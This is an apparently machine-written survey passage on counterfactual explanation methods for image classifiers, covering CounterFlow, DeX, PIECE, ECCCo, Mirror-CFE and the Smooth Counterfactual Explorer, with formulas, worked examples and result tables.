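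### Learning a direct route between classes

*CounterFlow*, from October 2026, trains one network in advance to transform an image of any class into an image of any other, so explaining a new query requires no search. The technique, flow matching, treats the transformation as a continuous change from time 0 to time 1. The network $v$ learns the velocity, which is the direction and speed at which each pixel should change at a given moment.

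Training needs examples of journeys, but no dataset contains a "4" together with the same person's "4" turned into a "9". CounterFlow uses approximate pairs:

1. Pick two classes at random, such as "4" and "9", and draw a batch of images that the classifier puts in each.
2. Pair each "4" with the most similar "9" in the batch, judging similarity by the codes of a variational autoencoder.
3. For a pair $(x_0, x_1)$, pick a random time $t$ and mix the two images: $x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$.
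4. Train the network to predict the straight-line velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from the mixed image, the time and the two class labels.
5. Move the mixed image a short distance along the predicted velocity, and penalise the network if the classifier does not recognise the result as a "9".

The loss for one pair is

$$\bigl\| v(x_t, t, c, c') - (x_1 - x_0) \bigr\|_2^2 + \lambda\, t\; \ell\bigl(g(x_{t + \Delta}),\, c'\bigr),$$

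where $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the slightly moved image. The factor $t$ gives the classifier little weight near the start of the journey and more towards the end. To explain a query, CounterFlow starts from the query itself and follows the predicted velocity in 40 short steps. It works directly on pixels, so no autoencoder limits the quality of the image.

The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels showing ten kinds of object. CounterFlow reached the intended class for 99.6 per cent of the digits and all the photographs. On CIFAR-10, the Fréchet distance between its counterfactuals and real images of the new class was 63, compared with 115 for C3LT, a method based on GANs. FastDiME needed about 900 times as much computation per image as CounterFlow and reached the intended class 16 per cent of the time. This comparison may favour CounterFlow, because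 FastDiME relies on a diffusion model made for other photographs and did far better on faces in Bender and colleagues' tests. On MNIST, LeapFactual stayed closer to the original digits and used about 200 times less computation than CounterFlow, but its images were the least like real digits of the new class.

Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with lower distances being better:

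| Version of CounterFlow | Reached intended class | Fréchet distance to new class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 100% | 63 |
| Random pairs instead of similar ones | 99.9% | 63 |
| No classifier term | 68.9% | 68 |
| Classifier term only | 48.9% | 445 |
| Network not told the classes | 8.6% | 122 |

When guided only by the classifier, the network produced images that were entirely off the manifold. Pairing similar images hardly affected realism, but it kept the results closer to the original class, with a Fréchet distance of 117 instead of 125. The version with no classifier term learned only how images of one class differ from images of another, yet it still changed the classifier's answer more than two thirds of the time. A method that uses little information about an accurate classifier can therefore produce many valid counterfactuals for it.

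The journeys also show how much a realistic counterfactual differs from the closest one. In most of the published examples, the classifier's answer changes early, and CounterFlow uses the remaining steps to make the image a better example of its new class. Someone who wanted the closest counterfactual would stop as soon as the answer changed.

Neither Fréchet distance measures whether each counterfactual resembles its own query. On MNIST, both are also computed from the features of the classifier being explained. Nobody has tried CounterFlow on large images. ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, and each pair would appear too rarely in training for CounterFlow to learn it easily. CounterFlow also has to be trained separately for each dataset, and the figures for computation per image don't include that training.

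### Editing concepts instead of pixels

Every method so far returns an image, and the reader has to work out what has changed. Browne and Swift imagined an explanation that names the change, such as a missing hubcap. Baia and Cavallaro (2025) come close to this in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* with DeX, a method they apply to classifiers that label photographs as private or public.

DeX relies on a pretrained model that converts both images and text into embeddings, lists of numbers in a shared space where a photograph of a car lies near the word "car". The classifier is a linear one that takes these embeddings as its input. For a photograph labelled private, DeX works as follows:

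1. One language model describes the photograph in a few sentences, and another reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "romantic moment".
2. DeX forms every combination of up to three tags. Ten tags give 175 combinations.
3. For each combination, it subtracts the embedding of a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of object", from the embedding of a phrase containing the tags. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction of that concept.
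4. It subtracts this direction from the photograph's embedding and runs the classifier again.
5. Among the combinations that change the answer to "public", it keeps those for which no other combination is both closer to the original and more confidently public. It then returns the three that differ most from one another.

For a picture of a driving licence, one explanation was the combination of "license", "woman" and "issuing agency". DeX found at least one explanation for 99 per cent of the private photographs in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92 per cent of those in VISPR. An earlier method that uses a fixed list of concepts found one for every photograph, but often had to alter more than 50 concepts at once.

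Baia and Cavallaro also checked how often random changes would switch a photograph's classification to "public". They added 200 random vectors to each embedding and counted only switches with a confidence of 0.7 or more. At least one vector succeeded for 3 per cent of the photographs in PrivacyAlert and 26 per cent of those in VISPR. DeX tries a similar number of combinations, so some of its explanations for VISPR may work more because the classification is fragile than because of the concept they name.

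The tags are another weak point. For a photograph of six people talking around a table, the description mentioned the people but the tags did not, so DeX could not test whether their presence was the reason for the classifier's decision. About a quarter of the tags in DeX's explanations were missing from a separate tagging model's list for the same photograph.

DeX offers a weaker guarantee of realism than methods that generate images. It removes only things presumed to be in the photograph, which keeps the explanation relevant, but it doesn't check whether the edited embedding matches any possible photograph. The embedding arithmetic is also approximate. When Baia and Cavallaro added the embeddings of two concepts and compared the sum with the embedding of both concepts written together, the average cosine similarity was 0.61, where 1 would mean the same direction. DeX also needs a classifier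 that works on shared embeddings of images and text, so it cannot explain an ordinary network that takes pixels as input.

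## Replacing unusual features with typical ones: the PIECE method

When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they tend to undo whatever was exceptional about it. If a man takes an unusual route home from work and dies in a crash, people say "if only he had taken his usual route", although he would also have survived if he had never learned to drive. Kenny and Keane used this tendency to design PIECE (Plausible Exceptionality-based Contrastive Explanations), a method for explaining image classifiers. They released it as a preprint in 2020 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2021.

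The man's route was exceptional compared with the days on which he got home safely. PIECE similarly compares the query with the counterfactual class, finds the latent features whose values would be unusual in that class, and replaces those values with typical ones. For the "8" that the network read as a "3", PIECE changes the features that would be unusual in an "8" and leaves the rest unchanged. This helps to keep the result similar to the query, but PIECE has no term that minimizes the change.

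### Starting from the query

PIECE generates its explanations with a GAN trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. A GAN cannot turn an image into a code, so PIECE first searches for a code $z$ whose image $G(z)$ resembles the query. The match is rarely exact, so the explanation can contain unintended differences from the query, as with REVISE.

The next step is to choose the counterfactual class. If the network classified the query correctly, the best choice is a class that the query already resembles, such as "4" for a "9". In later tests, PIECE's success depended heavily on this choice.

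### A hurdle model for each feature

PIECE was designed for networks whose latent features have passed through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. Each feature is therefore either 0 or positive, and researchers say it "fires" when it is positive.

A bell curve describes such a feature badly. Suppose a feature is 0 in 40 per cent of "8"s and close to 2 in the rest. Its average is 1.2, and a bell curve centred there would be highest at values that hardly any "8" has. Kenny and Keane use a hurdle model instead, which separates whether the feature fires from how strongly it fires. If $h_i$ is the value of feature $i$, the model for the counterfactual class is

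$$p(h_i) = (1 - \theta_i)\,\delta(h_i) + \theta_i\, q_i(h_i), \qquad h_i \ge 0 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probability that the feature fires in an image of that class, and $q_i$ is the distribution of its values when it does. The term $\delta(h_i)$ is 1 if the feature is 0, and 0 otherwise. PIECE estimates $\theta_i$ and $q_i$ separately for each feature from training images of the counterfactual class.

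The probabilities are only as accurate as the fitted curves. In *Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) fitted distributions to the latent features of simpler MNIST networks. About 70 per cent of the fits passed a standard statistical test, which they took as support for the approach, but nearly a third of the curves did not match the data well.

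### Finding the values that stand in the way

PIECE treats a value as exceptional if its probability in the counterfactual class is below a threshold, which Kenny and Keane set at 0.05. For example, if a feature fires in 98 per cent of the images classed as "8" but is 0 in the misread query, the probability of a 0 is $1 - 0.98 = 0.02$. PIECE flags the value because 0.02 is below the threshold.

The opposite case is a feature that fires in the query but in only 3 per cent of "8"s. A feature can also fire when it should but at an unusual strength. Suppose the first feature had been weakly active in the query instead of silent, with a value so low that only 2 per cent of the "8"s in which it fires have a lower one. To find how unusual this is, the silent "8"s have to be included:

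$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.04 .$$

This is still below 0.05, so the value is exceptional. If 10 per cent of the active "8"s had a lower value, the total would be about 0.12, and PIECE would not change the feature.

Even an ordinary "8" would have some flagged values. In a layer of 100 features, several would be in the lowest 5 per cent for their feature, and several in the highest. PIECE therefore replaces only the exceptional values that lower the network's score for the new class. The network computes its score for "8" by multiplying each latent feature by a weight and adding up the results, so an unusually low value lowers the score if its weight is positive, and an unusually high value lowers it if its weight is negative. PIECE keeps an unusually high value with a positive weight because it raises the score for "8".

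Each replacement is the model's expected value for that feature in the counterfactual class. If the feature in the example has a positive weight of 0.8 and averages 1.5 when it fires, PIECE raises it from 0 to about 1.5, which adds about 1.2 to the score for "8". The same change may also raise the score for "3" or another digit, so replacing every obstructive value doesn't guarantee that "8" will get the highest score.

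The earlier two-feature classifier, with the score $x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$, shows why this procedure tends to stay near the data. If its two inputs are latent features, and real "yes" cases all have $x_1$ above 1, with an average of 2, then the first value of the query $(0, 0)$ is exceptional and becomes 2. The second feature is 0 in every real "yes", so its value in the query is normal and PIECE leaves it unchanged. The result, $(2, 0)$, is a realistic "yes". The untested weight of 3, which moved the minimal edit off the manifold, has no effect because PIECE doesn't replace the second feature.

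### Drawing the result

The replacements produce a new list of latent features, $h'$, but a person needs an image. PIECE goes back to the GAN and searches for the code whose image has latent features as close as possible to that list:

$$z' = \arg\min_z\ \| h(G(z)) - h' \|_2^2 .$$

Here $h(G(z))$ is the list of latent features that the classifier computes for the generated image. The counterfactual is $G(z')$.

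An earlier version of PIECE, which Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) describe in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, returned the training image closest to the edited features instead of generating an image with a GAN. The returned image was always real, but it could differ from the query in slant, thickness or other features irrelevant to the class. Keane and colleagues say that the GAN helps to guarantee plausibility. It can also generate images that are not in the training set.

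### Stopping before the boundary

PIECE produces semifactuals by making the same changes but stopping sooner. It replaces the exceptional features in order from most to least unusual, checking the class as it goes. The semifactual is the last version that the network still puts in the original class.

Suppose the score for "3" is 2.0 higher than the score for "8", and five feature values are unusual for an "8". Replacing them in order with typical values narrows the gap by 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. After two replacements, "3" still leads by 0.4, and this version is the semifactual. The third replacement puts "8" ahead by 0.2. A minimal edit would stop there, but PIECE replaces all five to produce the counterfactual, which gives "8" a lead of 1.0. If the other digits have negligible probability, the probability of "8" is 0.55 after three replacements and 0.73 after five.

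*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) still used PIECE as one of eight standard semifactual methods. But in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) tested eight methods on seven datasets and concluded that a semifactual method does not need a counterfactual as a guide to get the best results.

### The original experiments

Kenny and Keane tested counterfactuals on 163 images from MNIST and 60 from CIFAR-10, comparing PIECE with other methods, including CEM, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search, and two minimal-edit methods. Both minimal-edit methods search the codes of a GAN, as PIECE does. The simpler one changes the code until the classifier gives the intended answer. The constrained one also penalises distance from the query's latent features.

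The simpler minimal edit makes the most informative comparison with PIECE, because the two methods differ mainly in what they aim for. If $g(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities and $Y_{c'}$ is the list with 1 for the counterfactual class and 0 for the others, the minimal edit searches for

$$\arg\min_z\ \| g(G(z)) - Y_{c'} \|_2^2$$

and stops once the class changes. PIECE aims for a list of typical latent features instead of an output.

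The measures were the mean and spread of the probability under dropout, the latent distance to the nearest training image, IM1 and substitutability. In the abstract of the 2020 preprint, Kenny and Keane claimed that PIECE generated the most plausible counterfactuals on several measures, and the best semifactuals. In the published abstract, they called the counterfactuals "highly plausible" and described only the semifactuals as the best.

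The dropout results are weak evidence for PIECE, because the minimal edits stop at the decision boundary, so they score about one half by design. PIECE goes further into the new class, as in the example with five replacements, so it should score higher even if its images are no better. A fairer test would continue the minimal edits until the network was equally confident in both sets of images, then compare how realistic the images were.

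The latent distance also favours PIECE because it compares images by the same features that PIECE sets to typical values. It therefore partly measures whether PIECE works as designed. IM1 and substitutability are more independent because they don't use the classifier's features.

The second experiment compared semifactuals for 60 images. This comparison was fairer than the first, because every semifactual has to stay on the query's side of the boundary. Both versions of the paper report that PIECE produced the best ones. The sample is small, though, and a good score does not show that a person would learn anything from seeing how far a digit can change.

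### Later tests by other researchers

Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, reran PIECE, both minimal-edit methods and two methods from a widely used software library. The library methods are the prototype search and one close to the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. They used six networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. They tried every class other than the original as the counterfactual class, with 100 images for each, instead of picking one class per image.

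| Method | MNIST: attempts that reached the class | MNIST: images with at least one success | CIFAR-10: attempts that reached the class | CIFAR-10: images with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |
| Minimal edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Constrained minimal edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient search on pixels | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| Prototype search | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

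Kareem and colleagues count a search that ran out of time as a failure, so some of PIECE's failed searches might have succeeded with a higher time limit. They also suspect bugs in the original code and settings that confined the search too tightly, since the loss sometimes kept rising as if the search was stuck. The low figure for MNIST therefore partly reflects one implementation.

The choice of class made a large difference. PIECE turned a "4" into a "9" in 57 per cent of attempts but a "7" into a "6" in only 9 per cent. It turned a "3" into an "8", the change in Kenny and Keane's own example, in 38 per cent of attempts, or 67 per cent excluding searches that timed out. Kenny and Keane's test was easier in this respect, because a misread digit usually has something in common with its true class. The share of images with at least one success is probably a better guide to how PIECE performs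 when the class is well chosen. Even so, PIECE could not reach any class for about a fifth of the MNIST images.

Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar weakness. On three MNIST networks, PIECE reached the new class in 37 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the distance measure, compared with 90 to 94 per cent for their own method. The networks were fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. PIECE was designed for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, so the test may have disadvantaged it.

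Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to PIECE's weak constraint on the class, which is consistent with the formula for drawing the image. The formula favours images whose features are close to the edited ones, but it has no term for the classifier's answer. The classifier may read the edited features as a clear "8", but the GAN cannot produce every combination of features, and the closest image it can draw may still be classified as a "3". Their own method requires the drawn image to belong to the new class and penalises pixel differences from the query. Adding the class requirement to PIECE would be an obvious repair, though it might also make the resulting image less typical.

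### How much the GAN contributes

When PIECE did reach the intended class, its images scored about the same as the minimal edits in Kareem and colleagues' test. On MNIST, its average IM1 was 3.0, compared with 3.5 and 3.3 for the two minimal-edit methods, where lower is better. This gap means little because the scores had standard deviations of about 10. Structural similarity measures how alike two pictures look. Compared with real images of the new class, PIECE's images averaged 0.57 on this measure, and those of the other two methods averaged 0.57 and 0.56. The methods were just as hard to tell apart on CIFAR-10.

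The averages also include only the successful attempts. PIECE succeeded less often on MNIST, and its successes were probably the easier changes, which alone could explain a small lead.

These results suggest that the GAN accounts for much of the plausibility. All three methods use a GAN to generate their images, so all three produce something digit-like, whether they aim for typical features or just for a different classification. The distances also support this. PIECE's digits were 15.5 from the queries on average, and the minimal edits were 15.7 and 15.8. If the edits accounted for most of the change, the minimal ones should have been clearly closer. A good part of the distance may come from redrawing the query with a GAN.

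This does not refute Kenny and Keane's results, because Kareem and colleagues did not repeat the dropout, latent-distance or substitutability tests. They also found that measures of plausibility hardly agree with one another. On MNIST, the correlation between IM1 and structural similarity was 0.01. Kareem and colleagues think that tests with people may be essential.

### One feature at a time

PIECE evaluates each latent feature separately, but features often vary together. For example, one feature might respond to the upper loop of an "8" and another to the lower loop, with both strong in large "8"s and both weak in small ones. If both are weak in the query, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.06, PIECE raises the first to its average and leaves the second unchanged, which gives a combination that no real "8" has.

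The GAN may hide this problem by generating a realistic digit anyway, but that digit's features will then differ from the ones PIECE selected. The sharp threshold makes this problem worse, because a tiny difference in probability determines whether PIECE moves a feature to its average or leaves it unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues address this by measuring change with a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which is designed to account for how features vary together. They also weight each feature by how much its distribution differs between the two classes. In one of their examples, "4"s and "9"s have similar values for one feature and very different values for another, so changing the second is much more likely to turn a "9" into a "4". PIECE does not compare the classes this way, because its hurdle models describe only the counterfactual class. However, Zhang and colleagues tested their method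 only on MNIST and report that part of the search is difficult for convolutional networks.

### Larger images and real users

Kenny and Keane tested PIECE only on tiny images. For a medical scan or a large photograph, PIECE would need a GAN that can generate that kind of image and closely reproduce the query. If the GAN leaves out a small lesion when it reproduces a scan, the explanation will lack the lesion whether or not the classifier relied on it. The earlier version, which returned a training image, avoids this requirement, but its explanations match the query less closely.

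Neither experiment tested whether the explanations help people understand the classifier. PIECE is based on a psychological finding about events that people recognise as exceptional, such as taking an unusual route home. But a latent feature with a probability of 0.02 is exceptional only in a statistical sense, and a person looking at the digit may not notice anything odd.

A 2022 study of misclassified images by Delaney and colleagues, including Keane, later provided some indirect support. They asked people to produce their own counterfactuals and found that people made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the new class. PIECE aims for much the same thing. But Delaney and colleagues compared these human explanations only with those from a minimal edit, CEM, the prototype search and REVISE, so they did not test whether PIECE's images resemble the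 ones people make.

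## The view that a counterfactual must be faithful to the classifier

A network might learn to classify faces as "smiling" or "serious" mainly from a dark copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, because most of the smiling faces in its training data had one. If somebody asks why it classified a particular face as serious, a method with a good generator returns the same face with a convincing smile and a darker tag, because smiles and dark tags went together in the generator's training data too. The new image is realistic and the network classifies it as smiling, but anyone who looks at the mouth will wrongly conclude that the network recognises smiles.

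Let $x_1$ be the strength of the smile and $x_2$ the darkness of the tag, both between 0 and 1, and let the network's score for "smiling" be $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2 - 0.5$. For a serious face without a tag, at $(0, 0)$, the closest point on the decision boundary is about $(0.06, 0.55)$, so nearly all of the change is in the tag. A generator that can only draw faces in which the smile and tag increase by equal amounts moves along the points $(z, z)$ and crosses the boundary at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The resulting image changes the smile and the tag equally, although the tag contributes nine times as much to the change in the score.

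Altmeyer and colleagues raise the general objection that a method that uses a generator relies on a second model to learn what the data look like, so its images no longer depend only on the classifier. Checking that the classifier's answer changes does not show whether an image is faithful, because every valid counterfactual passes that check. A better generator makes the problem worse, since it can produce a convincing image of the new class regardless of what the classifier has learned. CounterFlow often did this when its training ignored the classifier's output.

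The usual reply is that a search without a generator finds noise. In the tag example, the closest counterfactual exposed the fault because the network had only two named inputs. In a real photograph, the smallest change is usually a faint speckle, so the two photographs look identical and an auditor will not find out about the tag. Some researchers have therefore tried to get realistic images from the classifier itself.

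### Classifiers that resist small changes

The simplest way is to train the classifier differently. Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y) \Bigr].$$

The earlier two-feature classifier, with the score $x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$, shows why this helps. Ordinary training never corrected the weight of 3, because the second feature is 0 in all real data. Under adversarial training, the worst input change of length $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, which is $3.16\varepsilon$ with the weight of 3 and only $\varepsilon$ without it. Reducing the second weight now lowers the loss, so training pushes it towards 0. The gradient then points along the line of real data, and the closest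 counterfactual is realistic without a generator.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to change photographs, taking plain gradient steps that raised the score of another class. The results looked like members of that class, with zebra stripes or the colour of an orange. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), the same procedure on an ordinary classifier produces changes that people can neither see nor interpret.

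Santurkar and colleagues report a failed image edit that is more relevant to explanation than their successful ones. Gradient steps on a robust classifier trained only on horses and zebras did not turn one animal into the other, apparently because the classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds. The result succeeds as an explanation because the image does not show stripes that the classifier never used.

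Their images were still less realistic than a good generator's. On ImageNet, the Fréchet distance to real photographs was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for a leading GAN. Their images scored better than the GAN's on a measure that rewards images which another network classifies confidently, but they suspect this was because the images were in effect adversarial examples that also fooled the other network.

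The main limitation is that the method explains only adversarially trained classifiers. The ImageNet network was 45 per cent accurate, which few users would accept in exchange for clearer explanations. A weaker form of training may be enough, since *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites experiments in which training against a weak attack gave similarly meaningful gradients but little or no robustness. But training a robust network to stand in for an ordinary one would raise the original objection again, because the images would show what the substitute had learned rather than what the ordinary network had.

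### ECCCo: energy and uncertainty

Altmeyer and colleagues designed ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals) for existing classifiers whose gradients are available. Their definition of faithfulness depends on $p_\theta(x \mid c')$, the distribution implicit in the classifier. To make this computable, they borrow the idea of energy from a family of generative models. If $g_{c'}(x)$ is the network's raw score for the class, before conversion into a probability, then

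$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid c') = -\,g_{c'}(x), \qquad p_\theta(x \mid c') \propto e^{-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid c')} .$$

Inputs with a high score for "7" have low energy and count as typical of what the network has learned about "7"s. ECCCo searches for

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\bigl(g(x'), c'\bigr) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid c') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x') .$$

The first two terms favour inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class and that differ little from the original, as in the method of Wachter and colleagues. The third favours inputs that are typical according to the classifier.

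The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty and comes from conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible answers. It uses held-out images with known labels to set a threshold for how well a label must fit, chosen so that the correct label meets it in, say, 95 per cent of those images. For a new image, the set contains every label that meets the threshold. A clear "7" might get the set {7}, and an ambiguous one {7, 9}. ECCCo uses a smoothed version of the set's size and can penalise any excess over one label, which steers the search away from ambiguous images. This works with any classifier, even one whose probabilities are unreliable.

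Nothing in this loss refers to real data, except through the classifier and the held-out images. In the two-feature example, the energy of "yes" is $1 - x_1 - 3x_2$, which falls fastest in the direction $(1, 3)$. With squared distance and no other terms, the minimum is at

$$x' = x + \frac{\lambda_2}{2\lambda_1}\,(1, 3),$$

so a larger weight on the energy moves the counterfactual further off the manifold. ECCCo reproduces the classifier's quirk instead of correcting it, which is what its designers want. The energy in this example also has no lower limit, so only the distance term stops the search. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots on real networks too unless they restrain the energy term.

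To measure faithfulness, they generate examples from the classifier and see how close the counterfactual comes to them. Each example starts as random values and moves in small steps towards lower energy, with some noise added at every step:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j \mid c') + \epsilon_j r_j .$$

Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these generated examples. Implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the counterfactual class. Lower values are better for both. The table gives results for tabular data on California housing, using Euclidean distance, and for MNIST, using a measure of structural difference between images. A joint energy model is a classifier that has also learned to generate inputs.

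| Data and classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Housing, joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, simple network | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
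| | Wachter and colleagues | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The housing results are the best evidence for the objection to generators. REVISE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, produced equally plausible counterfactuals for both kinds of classifier (implausibility of 0.58 and 0.59), although the two had learned very different things about the data. ECCCo's implausibility fell from 1.94 to 0.69 when the classifier had learned what real inputs look like. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible patterns. They also found that counterfactuals can be both plausible and faithful, since REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo for the joint energy models.

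The evidence from images is much weaker. On MNIST, ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness was about 2 per cent, and its digits were further from real ones than those produced by the plain closest-counterfactual search. A variant that restricts the search to the main directions of variation in the data reduced implausibility to 0.306 but lost most of the advantage in faithfulness.

The measure also favours ECCCo, because it generates its examples from the same energy that ECCCo lowers. A more serious problem is that an ordinary classifier does not fully determine this energy. Adding the same amount to the raw scores of all ten digits leaves every probability unchanged, and the amount can differ from image to image. Two networks could therefore assign the same probabilities to every image and still have different energies. Joint energy models remove this freedom by training the energy directly,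 so the measure is most meaningful for these models, even though it is least needed there.

### Mirror-CFE: reflection across the boundary

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that methods with a separate encoder and generator do not follow the classifier's actual decision boundary. Their method, Mirror-CFE, first computes where the counterfactual should lie in the classifier's latent space, then generates an image.

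In the last layer of a network, the boundary between two classes is flat. If $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights and $b$ the difference between their constants, then $s(z) = w \cdot z + b$ is positive for the counterfactual class. Mirror-CFE treats this boundary as a mirror and moves the query's latent features $z$ towards their reflection:

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{s(z)}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

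At $k = 0.5$ the point is on the boundary, and the formula reduces to the one for the smallest Euclidean change. At $k = 1$ the point is the query's mirror image across the boundary, and the probabilities of the two classes are swapped. Values below 0.5 give semifactuals and values above 0.5 give counterfactuals, so a series of increasing values produces an animation from one class to the other. Chowdhury and colleagues think a doctor would learn more from watching a scan change gradually than from a single altered scan.

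If the two-feature classifier's inputs were latent features, Mirror-CFE would project the query $(0, 0)$ onto the boundary at $(0.1, 0.3)$ and reflect it to $(0.2, 0.6)$. It therefore follows the untested weight of 3, as ECCCo does. The reflected point is faithful to the boundary, but there may be no real image with those features.

A network trained by Chowdhury and colleagues then draws the image. They reward the network when the classifier gives the image the same probabilities as the latent point, and when a second network classifies the image as real. At first they also rewarded it for keeping the image close to the query, but it learned to return the query with invisible noise that changed the classification. They replaced this reward with one based on ratios of distances. For example, if the latent point is twice as far from a real "9" as from the query, the image should also be about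 twice as far from that "9" as from the query.

Mirror-CFE therefore still relies on a generator. The classifier alone determines the latent point, but the drawing network turns that point into an image, and it is trained to make images realistic. If the latent point corresponds to no real image, the network's output will be either odd or misleading.

### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender and colleagues keep the generator and change other parts of the search. They agree with the realists that a counterfactual should lie on the data manifold. But even there, a small change may flip the classifier's answer because of a local irregularity in the decision boundary, in which case the user learns nothing about how the classifier usually decides. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), is designed to ignore such irregularities.

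It begins by training a smoothed copy of the classifier. The copy learns to reproduce the original's answers on training images, adversarially altered images and blends of two images, and uses activation functions without sharp corners. Its gradient reflects broad trends in the original more than local bumps. SCE then works as follows:

1. Add noise to the current image, remove it with a diffusion model, and compute the smoothed copy's gradient through this process, much as ACE does with the original classifier.
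2. Move the image a short way along the gradient, but block any direction that an earlier counterfactual for the same query has already used.
3. Restore the parts of the image that have hardly changed, so that the change stays confined to few features.
4. Run the original classifier. If its answer has not changed, go back to step 1.
5. Store the counterfactual and start again from the query to look for a different one.

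Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removed the bow tie, the block in step 2 prevents the second from changing it, and step 3 favors removing only the hat over also changing the background. Finally, SCE groups the counterfactuals from the whole dataset by type of change and ranks the groups.

Smoothing makes SCE faithful to the classifier's general strategy but not to everything the classifier does. SCE uses the original classifier to check whether the answer has changed, but a smoothed copy guides the search, and that copy deliberately leaves out the original's irregularities. An engineer looking for stray dots that a fraudster could exploit would want to see those irregularities.

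Bender and colleagues tested SCE on CelebA faces with an added copyright tag whose visibility went with the "smiling" label. They used these measures:

- The flip rate is the share of attempts that change the classifier's answer.
- The non-adversarial rate is the share of those flips that also change the answer of a second copy of the classifier, trained from different random starting weights. It is meant to exclude changes that exploit one particular set of weights.
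- Sparsity compares the largest change with the average of the others, $1 - \text{avg}(|\Delta|)/\max(|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ lists the changes in meaningful attributes such as hair colour.
- Diversity is one minus the cosine similarity between the changes in two counterfactuals for the same query.
- Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that disappear after retraining with the help of the counterfactuals, measured on data where the tag no longer goes with smiling.

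| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 29.3% | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 72.5% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

Out of a hundred attempts, SCE produced 94 flips that also worked on the second copy of the classifier, ACE 19, DiME 11 and FastDiME 9. All four methods use a diffusion model, so a realistic generator was not enough to prevent changes that worked on only one set of weights. But on ordinary CelebA faces without a tag, ACE flipped more smiles than SCE (99 per cent of attempts against 81) and had a higher non-adversarial rate (98 per cent against 93).

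Bender and colleagues also removed one part of SCE at a time, using an artificial dataset called Square rather than faces. Each image contains a small square that is either dark or bright, and its brightness is correlated with that of the background. The classifier had learned to rely on the background.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
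| No projection onto the manifold | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| No smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| No sparsity | 100.0% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| No forced diversity | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

Removing the diffusion model, which keeps the search on the manifold, cut the non-adversarial rate from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent. The flip rate also halved, so only about a fifth of all attempts gave a confirmed change. This strongly supports the reply to the objection, and it comes from researchers who rank faithfulness above image quality. The generator did not obscure the fault here, and the explanations exposed it less well without the generator. But real photographs are far more complicated than Square images, which vary in only four ways, so there are many more ways for a generator to add false details.

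The "user" in the gain measure is a simulated oracle, a program that judges each counterfactual with access to the right answers. Bender and colleagues regard this as a reproducible substitute for a study with people. The oracle's judgments can show that the images contain information about the fault, but not that a person would notice it.

### How far the measures can be trusted

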